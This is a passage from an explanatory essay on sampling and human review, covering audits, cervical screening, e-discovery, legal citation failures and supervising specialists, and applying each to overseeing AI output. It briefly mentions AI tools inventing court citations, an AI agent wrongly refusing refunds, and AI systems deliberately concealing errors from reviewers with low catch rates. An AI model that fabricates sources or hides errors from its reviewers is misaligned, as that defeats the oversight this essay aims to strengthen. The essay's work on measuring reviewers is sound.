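| B | $900 | $2,100 | 2,000th |
| C | $4,000 | $6,100 | None |
| D | $7,500 | $13,600 | 7,000th and 12,000th |
| E | $300 | $13,900 | None |

The auditor examines customers B and D. Customer D was certain to be selected, because its balance is larger than the interval.

If all the selected balances are correct, the auditor can conclude at 95% confidence that the total is overstated by no more than $15,000. Suppose instead that two of the selected balances, of $10 and $20, are entirely false. The errors add up to only $30, but each selected dollar represents $5,000 of the accounts, so the projected overstatement is $10,000. Adding an allowance for sampling risk brings the upper limit to $31,500, more than twice what the auditor can tolerate. An auditor who dismissed the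 $30 as trivial would reach the wrong conclusion.

The method could work well for an AI agent that pays refunds or approves expenses, since reviewers would spend most of their time on the largest payments. It is much worse at finding underpayments. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the log records a payment of $0, and a sample of dollars paid can never select it. The supervisor would need a second sample of the refusals, perhaps weighted by the amount each customer asked for.

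### Rescreening Pap smears

Before a US laboratory reports Pap smear results, federal rules require a qualified person to recheck at least 10% of the smears that its screeners have read as normal. The laboratory must choose these cases at random but include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and its screeners should not know which slides it will choose. The College of American Pathologists' accreditation checklist applies the 10% minimum to each screener's cases, according to CAP Today.

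This design is sensible but works badly because the reviewers miss so much. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which rescreening caught only 30% of missed abnormalities when the mildest category was counted, and none when only more serious ones were counted. At the 30% rate, a laboratory that rescreens a random tenth of its negative slides finds about 3% of the abnormalities its screeners missed.

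The same low catch rate makes the screeners look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 slides are abnormal and the screeners miss 200 of them. If the laboratory rescreened every negative slide with a catch rate of 30%, it would find 60 and conclude that the screeners had caught 800 out of 860, or 93%, when they had really caught 80%. Rescreening 10% of the negative slides and scaling up the result would produce the same overestimate. Most US laboratories reported that their screeners caught well above 95% of abnormal slides, according to Renshaw and colleagues, while large blinded studies found that screeners caught around 80%.

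A review that finds very few errors can therefore be a sign that the reviewer is missing them. In a comment to a US advisory committee, Gill (2012) described a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 Pap tests over three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. The rescreeners were probably missing errors too, although some of the 33 may have been excellent.

To correct for this, the laboratory has to measure the reviewer's catch rate. At McGill University Health Center, Renshaw and colleagues had one screener glance at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds before a different screener read it in full without knowing the first result. The researchers counted how many of the slides that a pathologist later confirmed as abnormal had been missed in the quick look, and used that figure to correct their estimate for the full reading. Across 51,792 slides, the laboratory's screeners caught 85%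 to 88% of abnormalities, but individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. The correction is probably too small if some slides are so hard that both screeners miss them.

*Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) reports that British laboratories were advised to recheck every negative slide for 60 seconds, because this prevented as many missed abnormalities as rescreening 10% of them at normal speed. At least two Welsh laboratories also mixed in slides known to be abnormal to test the process.

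A supervisor of AI can do the same by planting errors in the output under review, but a handful is not enough. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Ruling out a 1% error rate would then take from about 340 to 650 items in which the reviewer finds no errors. Planting 100 errors would narrow the range for the catch rate to about 60% to 79% if the reviewer found 70 of them. The planted errors also need to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

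### Searching the discarded documents

Lawyers use sampling to find out what a search has missed. In US lawsuits, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers use keywords or trained software (technology-assisted review) to decide which documents people should read or hand over. The discarded documents are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion.

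In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), two lawsuits over the price of a drug, the parties had agreed on keyword searches but not on how to check them. The drug company offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs had reason to believe documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents that the searches had not returned. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs and noted that the company had offered no evidence that sampling would be expensive.

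The plaintiffs had asked for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The usual formula for a margin of error m is

n = (1.96 ÷ m)² × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share of relevant documents in the null set. Since nobody knows q in advance, lawyers assume the worst case of 50%, which gives a sample of about 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on one such figure, 2,399.

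The other side wants to know recall, the share of the relevant documents that the search found. A sample this large can give a precise estimate of elusion but still leave recall uncertain. Suppose a search finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards 1 million others. Reviewers sample 2,400 of the discarded documents and find 24 relevant ones, an elusion of 1%. At that rate, the search missed 10,000 relevant documents and found only about half of the total. Allowing for sampling error, recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 61%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) criticizes the customary samples because the margin of error for recall is several times larger than the advertised one.

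Grossman and Cormack also object to testing only one step of a search. If keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers keep 75% of what the software kept, the whole process finds 42%. Someone who tested only the software would report 80%. AI systems that retrieve documents, select passages and summarize them can also lose information at each step, so a supervisor should sample the original documents as well as the summaries.

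The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case in which Grossman served as special master, addresses several of these problems. When a party uses technology-assisted review, it draws 500 documents from those it identified as relevant, 500 from those that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 from those that the software excluded. An expert on the case then reviews all 3,000 without knowing which pile each came from. The calculation might look like this, with invented results:

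| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 50,000 | 450 of 500 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 100,000 | 10 of 500 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by software | 850,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 8,500 |

Recall is 45,000 ÷ 55,500, or 81%. If the lawyers had sampled only the documents the software excluded and assumed that all 50,000 in the first pile were relevant, they would have estimated 85%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of the same tendency to overestimate recall. Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but does not prove the review was good. The parties must also consider how important the missed documents are, since one email about fixing prices matters more than twenty copies of a lunch invitation.

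Courts do not always make a party share such figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches and then used a generative AI tool to judge relevance. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs wanted the tool to run on all the agreed files, but the judge refused. According to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), the judge also refused their request for elusion estimates and the tool's error rate, partly because they had not pointed to a "specific deficiency" in LinkedIn's process.

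That puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, since a sample may be the only way to discover the deficiency. Two days later, in a case between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, a court in the same district did order a sample of documents classed as not relevant. According to the legal software company DISCO, the parties in that case had not agreed on terms for transparency, and there was a specific challenge to the tool's results. DISCO advises settling the terms of validation early. That also makes sense for a company buying an AI service, which could reserve the right in its contract to draw its own random samples.

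### Tightening and relaxing inspection

Factories that inspect a series of batches adjust the amount of checking to recent results. The international standard for this is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Inspection starts at a normal level. If quality gets worse, the inspector switches to tightened inspection, and if it stays bad, stops accepting work on the basis of samples. If quality is consistently good, the inspector can take smaller samples and may eventually skip some batches chosen at random. These rules protect the buyer and give the producer a reason to improve, since good work makes inspection cheaper. ISO (2026) also lists records and administrative procedures among the things that can be inspected this way.

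Suppose a supervisor reads 100 of an AI system's outputs each week and tightens review after any week with two or more errors. Assume the supervisor notices every error. If the true error rate is a satisfactory 0.5%, the supervisor will tighten review unnecessarily in about 9% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 3%, the supervisor has an 81% chance of reacting in the first week. After several good months, the supervisor might cut the sample to 50. The supervisor would then tighten review unnecessarily in under 3% of weeks, but the chance of reacting to the jump in the first week would fall to 44%. One solution is to tighten review after a single error whenever the sample is small.

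The option to stop matters as much as the others, because a supervisor who responds to every bad week by reading more may end up correcting most of the system's work by hand. If tightened review keeps finding too many errors, the system should stop doing that task until someone fixes the cause.

### Sampling AI output

It is easier to draw a good sample from an AI system's logs than from paper files, because a computer can pick items at random from a complete log in seconds. Most of the audit firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues still let auditors pick items haphazardly, without random numbers, although some evidence suggests that people struggle to do this without bias.

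Convenient ways of choosing items can make a sample unrepresentative. The AICPA warns against relying on a few blocks, such as every voucher from three days of the year, because that is a sample of only three days, however many vouchers it contains. Reading only what an agent did on Tuesday afternoon has the same flaw. Taking every tenth item can also go wrong. In the AICPA's example, a payroll lists work crews of ten with the leader always in the same position, so the auditor selects either every leader or none. Similarly, if an agent logs the same ten steps in the same order for each job, a reviewer who takes every tenth entry might see only the step where it saves a file.

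Computers can also sort output by task, language or customer before anyone draws a sample. The supervisor can then read more of the risky kinds, and sorting can make the overall estimate more precise. But scoring each kind separately takes a lot of reading. A supervisor who wants to rule out a 1% error rate for each of 12 kinds needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean items. A single mixed sample may contain too few items of the rarer kinds. If 2% of insurance claims are in Spanish, a random sample of 299 claims contains about six of them, and even if all six are clean, they rule out only error rates above about 39%.

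The main difficulty with sampling is that the results go out of date. A random sample describes the batch it came from, and any conclusion about next month's work assumes that the work will be similar. ISO's standard covers a series of batches from one producer, and inspectors have to apply it separately to each production process. The AICPA expects auditors to reconsider last year's results if the company has changed its controls or staff. A change that resets trust in an AI system, such as a new model, therefore calls for a new sample too.

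Frequent changes therefore limit how low an error rate a supervisor can demonstrate. If reviewers read 300 outputs a month and the vendor replaces the model every month, even a perfect record never rules out an error rate much below 1%. If the same version does similar work for ten months, the reviewers can combine their samples, and 3,000 clean outputs rule out a rate of 0.1%. A service that reduces review in phases, as Utah's pilot of prescription renewals does, can use the same arithmetic to work out what error rate a clean phase rules out. The calculations all depend on the catch rate, which could be close to zero for errors that a system deliberately conceals.

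## How reviewers fail and how much one reviewer can handle

A reviewer's catch rate can also be close to zero for errors that nobody has tried to hide. In several recent court cases, lawyers signed documents that cited nonexistent judgments. Anyone could have discovered this by looking up the citations in a free database.

### Invented citations that passed through supervising lawyers

*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment, deals with two such cases. In the first, a man wanted his local council to house him while it reconsidered his housing application. A legal charity ran his case and hired a trainee barrister to write the legal argument. She cited five judgments that did not exist. The reference number she gave for one belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

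The charity's solicitor and paralegal did not look up the cases. They relied on barristers as specialists and did not normally check their citations. In February 2025 the council's lawyer wrote that he could not find the five judgments, and he wrote again two weeks later. The barrister drafted a reply, told the paralegal that she herself was still learning, and asked if someone could review it. The solicitor answered that the paralegal could send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". The reply dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors".

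A judge ordered the barrister and the charity to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court then referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It decided against contempt proceedings, though it thought the barrister had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. The court cleared the paralegal, who had passed every problem on to the solicitor or the barrister. The solicitor did nothing useful with what she sent him.

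In the second case, a client suing for £89.4 million did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others did not support the argument. One invented judgment was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Looking up all 45 citations at five minutes each would have taken less than four hours.

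A barrister had also seen the documents in that case. According to the solicitor's side, he advised against making the application but did not mention the false citations. He may have been reading only to judge whether the application could succeed, which he could do without looking up the cited cases. A supervisor who hears that two lawyers have read a document still needs to know what each was checking.

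Large firms with formal checks have had the same problem. On April 18, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for a filing with citations that AI had invented. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that another firm in the case, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell said in its letter that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that a secondary review had missed the false citations. The coverage mentions an apology and a corrected filing but no sanction.

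Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) describes how the firm required two training modules, recorded who had completed them, and had a manual telling lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm still had to make roughly 40 corrections across several documents, though some were for ordinary human mistakes. Its training records could show that a lawyer had finished the modules, but not that anyone had opened the cited cases.

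*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that a database of similar incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involve small firms or people without a lawyer, and some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many filings used AI. False citations are also unusually easy to discover because the other side has a reason to look them up, while nobody has the same reason to reread a contract summary or an internal memo.

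### Making supervisors sign for specific checks

The High Court listed several sets of professional guidance on AI and concluded that publishing guidance was "insufficient" by itself. Evidence from the next few months supported that view. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), immigration judges reported a considerable increase in false citations in the second half of 2025, after the High Court's Ayinde judgment was widely publicised.

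The tribunal held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. In one of its two cases, a senior solicitor let his brother, a very junior caseworker, draft a legal challenge and did not check the result, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The solicitor was also the firm's compliance officer.

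The tribunal has also changed its claim form. A lawyer must now sign a statement that each authority exists, can be found with the citation given, and supports the point it is cited for. This seems better than a general promise of accuracy, because nobody can honestly confirm the last part without reading the case. But a lawyer can sign a specific statement out of habit too, and both of the tribunal's cases began before the change, so they don't show whether it works.

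Punishing supervisors is also unlikely to help if they have no time to check. A US magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with false AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them but spared the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it. A firm could prevent this by refusing to file anything that reaches the reviewer too late to check.

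### Audits that passed two reviews

Auditing has better data because inspectors re-examine finished audits. The PCAOB records a "Part I.A" deficiency when the auditor issued a report without enough appropriate evidence to support it. By then, the engagement partner should have reviewed the work and an uninvolved partner should have approved the report. A deficiency therefore usually means two senior people missed a problem or accepted it.

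*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates. Inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

| Type of firm | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms auditing more than 100 public companies | 52% | 18% |
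| Other US firms auditing 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports rates of 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, compared with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. All four firms work under the same supervision rules, so requiring review does not guarantee its quality.

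The PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because they look risky and only some at random, as Ho and Flook point out, so the figures do not mean that 23% of all audits are deficient. The PCAOB (2026) also notes in its report on Deloitte that most kinds of deficiency do not necessarily mean that a company's accounts contain a material misstatement. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor never checked the stock in a warehouse, even if all the stock is there.

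It is also unclear how much audits have improved. The published deficiency rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of deficient audits that inspectors find and keep in the final report. Suppose 25% of inspected audits are deficient and inspectors report 80% of those, giving a published rate of 20%. The published rate would fall to 8% if the true rate dropped to 10%, or if the true rate stayed at 25% and inspectors reported only 32% of the deficient audits.

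CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in 2025, when the earlier trend would have put it at 14% to 17%. The post estimates the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication. The post acknowledges that its explanation is speculative.

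Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its own result. The rate for non-US members of global networks rose slightly, which is some evidence against a general loosening of standards, though not against leniency toward the biggest US firms. Jha quotes the PCAOB's chairman as saying the regulator was working to identify the causes. One way would be to have experienced inspectors regrade a random selection of old and new audit files without seeing the original findings. If they found about as many problems as the published reports for 2023 but far more than those for 2025, the inspections would have changed.

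### Setting a limit on workload

How much one person can review depends on how long a proper check takes and how hurrying affects their accuracy. Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day to check customer letters, and 5% of the letters contain an error. The catch rates below are invented, but it is realistic that they fall as the reviewer speeds up.

| Minutes per letter | Letters reviewed per day | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
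|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 80 | 60% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 200 | 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 400 | 10% | 2.0 | 18.0 |

The reviewer catches about as many errors at 200 letters a day as at 80, but misses nearly five times as many. A manager who counts only the errors caught would see no harm in the faster pace. If the manager can accept errors in 2% of the letters sent, the reviewer should check no more than 80 a day.

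This limit works only if the remaining letters wait or go to another reviewer. If the company sends all 400 letters anyway, a strict limit would let more errors reach customers, because a reviewer who carefully reads 40 letters stops 1.6 errors, while one who skims 200 stops 2.5. An employer who caps the reviewer's workload also has to cap the output, hire more reviewers, or decide which letters can safely go out unread.

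The software company that He and colleagues studied did not limit its output in this way. As each reviewer's load roughly doubled, more changes went through without any human review. The charity in the Ayinde case had few staff and very many clients. The High Court accepted that the charity was overstretched but thought this made professional standards all the more important. The charity could not hire enough staff to solve the problem, but it could have reserved time for five-minute checks that prevent a disaster.

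US rules on cervical screening limit haste by capping the number of slides one person may screen in a day. The cap is easy to enforce because an inspector can count slides, but it cannot guarantee accuracy. Individual screeners at McGill caught from 64% to 100% of abnormalities, so a workload that is safe for one person may be too much for another. It makes more sense to base each reviewer's limit on their own measured catch rate and to lower it when the work becomes harder.

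### What a stable revert rate can miss

The share of changes that developers reverted did not rise at the company that He and colleagues studied. But developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is the best solution. They often fix a fault with another change instead, and the revert rate does not include those fixes.

Suppose 10% of changes contain a defect and developers revert 20% of the defective ones, giving a revert rate of 2%. If the share with defects rises to 15% but busier developers revert only 13% of those, the revert rate is still about 2%. A larger number of changes might itself make developers revert less often, because removing faulty code can break the newer features that depend on it.

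Some defects also take a long time to appear. A change that lets any customer open another customer's invoices may go unnoticed until someone tries it. Code that duplicates an existing function causes no failure by itself, but engineers may later fix a bug in one copy and forget the other.

Even if the error rate is constant, more changes mean more failures. A company that reverts 2% of 1,000 changes a month has 20 failures. At 3.1 times the volume it has 62, and its customers experience all of them. A better test of quality would be to have experienced engineers look for defects in a random sample of changes from before and after the increase, with dates and authors hidden as far as possible. The company could also count how many changes needed a repair within three months.

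### Trusting the machine and missing rare errors

A reviewer with plenty of time can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. People make the same mistake with trusted colleagues. In the Ayinde case, the solicitor accepted the barrister's account that the citations contained only minor errors, even though the council's lawyer had written to him that the cited judgments did not exist.

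AI output makes this harder because false details can look as convincing as true ones. In its other case, the Upper Tribunal asked Google's AI search about an invented judgment called *Horleston*. The answer listed the judges who had supposedly decided the case, all of whom could plausibly have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time. When the tribunal reworded the question, it got different names.

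The High Court therefore saw little value in asking an AI tool to state its uncertainty or identify weaknesses in its own argument. It told lawyers to check the output against an authoritative source, such as an official database of judgments. Similarly, a nurse who suspects that a dose is wrong should check the prescribing guide, because a second explanation from the same system may be equally fluent and still wrong.

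Above the Law suggests that lawyers edit less carefully when they join late and receive a finished AI draft. That is plausible, but the Sullivan & Cromwell letter does not establish it. The secondary reviewers may have trusted the software, trusted the colleagues who should have checked the draft first, or been rushing to file an emergency motion, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

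Reviewers also tend to miss rare errors, partly because most of their suspicions turn out to be wrong when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80% of bad items and 5% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 items are bad, the reviewer will suspect about 125 items, and 64% of those suspicions will be right. If only one item in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer will suspect about 51, and fewer than 2% of those suspicions will be right. After following up dozens of false alarms, most people would start to ignore their suspicions.

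Anthropic's test of permission prompts is consistent with this. Testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among ordinary ones. The test does not show whether they missed the rest because of rarity, automation bias or lack of interest, but it suggests that better AI can make its reviewers worse. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 20%, fewer errors get through, but the reviewer now contributes very little. An employer could then easily credit the reviewer for safety that comes from the model.

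### Whether a rule requiring human review does harm

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly rejects many claims, and critics demand that the agency withdraw it. If an official has to approve each rejection, the agency can answer that a person makes the final decision, even if the official approves nearly all of them after a few seconds each. The rule then makes it easier to keep bad software in use and lets the agency blame the official for wrong rejections.

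The evidence from law gives this argument some support. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies, training and a second review, and told the judge that these safeguards were designed to prevent this kind of failure. A client who asked the firm about AI before April 2026 could have received the same description and found it convincing.

The main reply is that review can be tested and improved, so a low catch rate is a reason to change how people review but not necessarily to give up on human oversight. Radiologists and cervical screeners catch most abnormalities, and Claude Code users rarely reject single commands but reject whole plans fairly often.

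That reply is convincing only if someone does the testing. Suppose the agency's software wrongly rejects 100 claims and a test shows that officials catch 14% of wrongful rejections. About 86 people still lose their benefits, and the agency should have to defend the software on that basis. If the agency hasn't measured the catch rate, it seems fair to treat the rate as zero when deciding whether the software is safe enough to use. This would also give agencies a reason to measure it.

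### Measuring the catch rate and protecting the reviewer's judgment

Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate. Anthropic's test did this, and its result was much clearer than the users' approval rate had been. So there is good evidence that planted errors reveal poor review. There is less evidence that they make reviewers more careful, though people probably read more closely if they know that some errors are tests.

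That extra care can distort the result. If real errors occur once in 1,000 items and a manager plants one in every 20, reviewers may stay more alert than they would in ordinary work, which would make the measured catch rate too high. It is better to plant errors rarely over months and combine the results. The manager also needs a record of every planted error and a reliable way to remove it. A law firm should run such tests on a copy of a brief, because a false citation that the reviewer misses could otherwise reach a judge.

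A supervisor who doesn't want to plant anything can have two people review the same items separately. If the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and they have m in common, the estimated total is

a × b ÷ m

If one reviewer finds 30 errors, a second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. By that estimate, the first reviewer caught about 75% and the second about 60%. Together they found 36, so they missed about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for the other.

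A different remedy is needed for automation bias, which is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer working alone would get 15% wrong, and we assume for simplicity that the two make their mistakes independently. A reviewer who decides first will disagree with the AI in about 185 cases, including about 43 of its 50 errors, and a third person can then review the disagreements. If the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and drops half of the objections they would otherwise have raised, they will object to only about 21 of the errors.

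The third person is necessary because the AI is right in most of those 185 cases. If the reviewer overruled it whenever they disagreed, wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 150.

This requires the reviewer to do the whole task, so most of the labor saved by using AI is lost. It is probably worth doing for high-stakes decisions and for a small random sample of the rest. The MASAI breast-screening trial used a less laborious version, in which radiologists were instructed to display the program's marks last. The trial did not compare this with showing the marks first, so we can't tell from it how much the order helped.

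Lawyers could also use a version that takes less work to check citations. The reviewer would get a list of reference numbers without the draft, open each case, write one sentence about what it decided, and only then compare the sentences with the draft. One of the five references in the Ayinde case would have led the reviewer to a dispute about business rates, although it was cited in an argument about homelessness.

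## How professions review specialists who know more than they do

Auditors cannot look up how long a company's pensioners will live. To audit estimates like that, they turn to specialists, people with skill in a field other than accounting or auditing, such as actuaries (who estimate the cost of uncertain events such as deaths), property valuers and petroleum engineers. Specialists provided 16.8% of PwC's audit hours, according to the firm's *2025 Audit Quality Report*. The audit partner remains responsible for the result, and so has to review work that the partner could not have done.

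US auditors could once defer to specialists much more than they can now. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2019) describes the older rule, which made the specialist responsible for choosing suitable methods and assumptions. The auditor would ordinarily use the findings unless they seemed unreasonable. The PCAOB tightened the rule for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020. When a company's own specialist has produced an estimate, auditors must now evaluate the data, the significant assumptions and the methods behind it.

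Some commenters objected that auditors were not qualified to evaluate a specialist's work. The PCAOB answered that auditors only have to decide whether the work is good enough evidence for a number in the accounts, and need not redo it or check that it meets every technical standard in the specialist's field.

### Supervising an actuary

In audits by large firms, the company's actuary often calculates the pension liability and an actuary on the audit firm's staff helps to check it. Appendix C of the PCAOB's AS 1201 covers supervision of the audit firm's actuary.

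The auditor and the actuary first agree on and document what the actuary will do. The actuary might test the company's calculation or produce a separate estimate to compare with it. They also decide who will test the data and who will evaluate the assumptions and methods. Without that agreement, each could assume the other had checked the list of pensioners. The auditor tells the actuary about anything at the company that could affect the work, such as a plan to close a factory. The actuary agrees to provide a report or equivalent documentation.

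How closely the auditor supervises the actuary depends on the risk of misstatement and the actuary's skill at the particular task, as with other audit staff, but also on how much the audit conclusion relies on the actuary's work. The SEC notice illustrates task-specific skill with a valuer who knows oil reserves but not coal reserves.

When the report arrives, the auditor checks that the actuary did the agreed work, and that the conclusions fit the actuary's results, the other evidence and what the auditor knows about the company. If they don't, the auditor has to do more work or ask the actuary to do it. The same usually applies if the report has a disclaimer that limits its use, an important assumption has no reasonable basis, or the method was inappropriate.

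The PCAOB argued that auditors can make these checks without deep knowledge of the specialist's field. That is convincing for most of the checks, but an auditor could still miss an inappropriate method that happened to produce a plausible number.

### What an auditor can check in a pension estimate

Suppose a manufacturer owes its pensioners $10 million a year, and its actuary expects the payments to last 25 years. The liability is what those payments are worth today:

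liability = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

where n is the number of years and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate used to convert future payments into today's money. At 5.4%, the liability is about $135 million. A real actuary would model each pensioner separately, but this version is enough to show how much different mistakes matter.

| Mistake | Reported liability | What the auditor can check | What the auditor mostly takes on trust |
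|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 6.4% | $123 million | Published bond yields | How well the chosen bonds match the timing of the payments |
| 5% of pensioners missing from the data | $129 million | Payroll and payment records | Very little |
| Payments expected for 22 years | $127 million | Whether actuaries generally accept the life-expectancy table | Whether the table suits these workers |
| Fault in the actuary's model | Could be anything | The result of a simpler calculation | The details of the model |

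The discount rate is one of the easier inputs to check. Companies must base it on the yields of high-quality corporate bonds, as Barnett Waddingham's *Pension accounting snapshot* explains for UK schemes, and US practice is similar. Auditors can also compare it with other companies' rates. NEPC's *2026 Corporate DB Peer Study Survey Results* (2026) gives an average of 5.4% for US plans in 2025, up from 2.5% in 2020. At the 2020 rate, the same pensions would have been valued at $184 million, so an out-of-date rate could easily be a bigger problem than a subtle fault in the model.

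Testing the list of pensioners takes no actuarial knowledge either. The auditor can pick people from the payment records and look for them on the actuary's list, then do the same in reverse. Deloitte's *Financial Reporting Considerations Related to Pension and Other Postretirement Benefits* says that many companies prepare the data before the end of the year and project it forward. The auditor should therefore also ask what has changed since the data was prepared.

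Life expectancy is harder for the auditor to check. A mortality table based on office workers may be wrong for people who spent 30 years in a foundry, and the auditor has to rely heavily on the audit firm's actuary to notice.

The company's actuary may also use a proprietary model that the auditor cannot open, and the PCAOB does not require access to it. The auditor can read a description of the model, examine its inputs and outputs, or compare its result with another model's. The formula above could serve as a crude comparison model. With it, the auditor would detect that a reported liability of $95 million was wrong, but would miss a $3 million mistake in the treatment of widows' pensions.

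Many failures that inspectors find have little to do with the auditor's lack of expertise. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) describes auditors who put the company specialist's report in the file and did nothing else to evaluate it. Others examined the assumptions and the financial data but never tested the employee data. In earlier inspections, some auditors ignored contrary evidence that their own specialist had found. Failures involving auditors' own specialists later became less common at some firms, and the SEC notice suggests that earlier and more frequent communication may have helped.

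### Why an outside specialist must also be objective

An actuary on the audit firm's staff must follow the same rules on independence from the audited company as the auditors. Those rules do not cover an actuary hired from outside. PCAOB's *AS 1210* therefore requires the auditor to assess the outside specialist's objectivity as well as their credentials, experience and reputation. The auditor looks for shareholdings, business dealings, family relationships and other ties to the company.

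The actuary's objectivity matters most for assumptions the auditor can't easily check. In the example, assuming 22 years of payments instead of 25 cuts the liability by more than $8 million. An actuary who wanted to please the company would be better off skewing that assumption than the discount rate, which anyone can compare with bond yields. The auditor may not be able to judge the life-expectancy table but can find out whether the actuary's employer owns shares in the company.

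The PCAOB treats a specialist's objectivity as a matter of degree. If a tie to the company affects the specialist's objectivity, the auditor must either hire another specialist or examine the data, assumptions and methods more closely. If the specialist has very little objectivity, the auditor evaluates the work as if the company's own specialist had done it.

Auditors also need to review some company specialists' work more closely than others'. The SEC notice describes a petroleum engineer who reports to the company's chief financial officer and whose pay depends partly on the company's earnings. The auditor needs stronger evidence for that engineer's estimates than for those of an experienced actuary at a respected firm with no other ties to the company that hired it.

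### Supervising through another auditor

Sometimes the lead auditor has the skill to review the work but is too far away from it. Suppose a US firm audits a manufacturer with the help of a German firm, which supervises a Polish firm at one of the factories. Under paragraphs .14 and .15 of AS 1201, the PCAOB lets the German firm instruct the Polish firm and review its work. The US firm must evaluate the German firm's supervision, and can take the German firm's review into account when deciding how much of the Polish firm's work, if any, to read itself.

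The US firm can learn little about the quality of the German firm's review from the corrected Polish file. If six errors remain, the German firm may have caught 14 of 20 errors or none of six. The US firm needs to see the review notes and, ideally, reread part of the Polish work as it was before corrections. If it finds 10 errors there and the German firm had caught seven of them, the German firm's catch rate is probably around 70%.

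This works because the lead auditor could have reviewed the Polish file directly. Evaluating one actuary's supervision of another would be much harder, since the lead auditor might not recognize the errors that the supervising actuary missed.

### Expert testimony and second opinions

US courts screen specialists' methods. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose whom to trust, outlines the main tests for scientific testimony. From 1923, under *Frye v. United States*, the principle or method behind the testimony had to be generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court recommended that judges combine four criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient. One is still general acceptance, and another is whether other scientists have reviewed and published the evidence.

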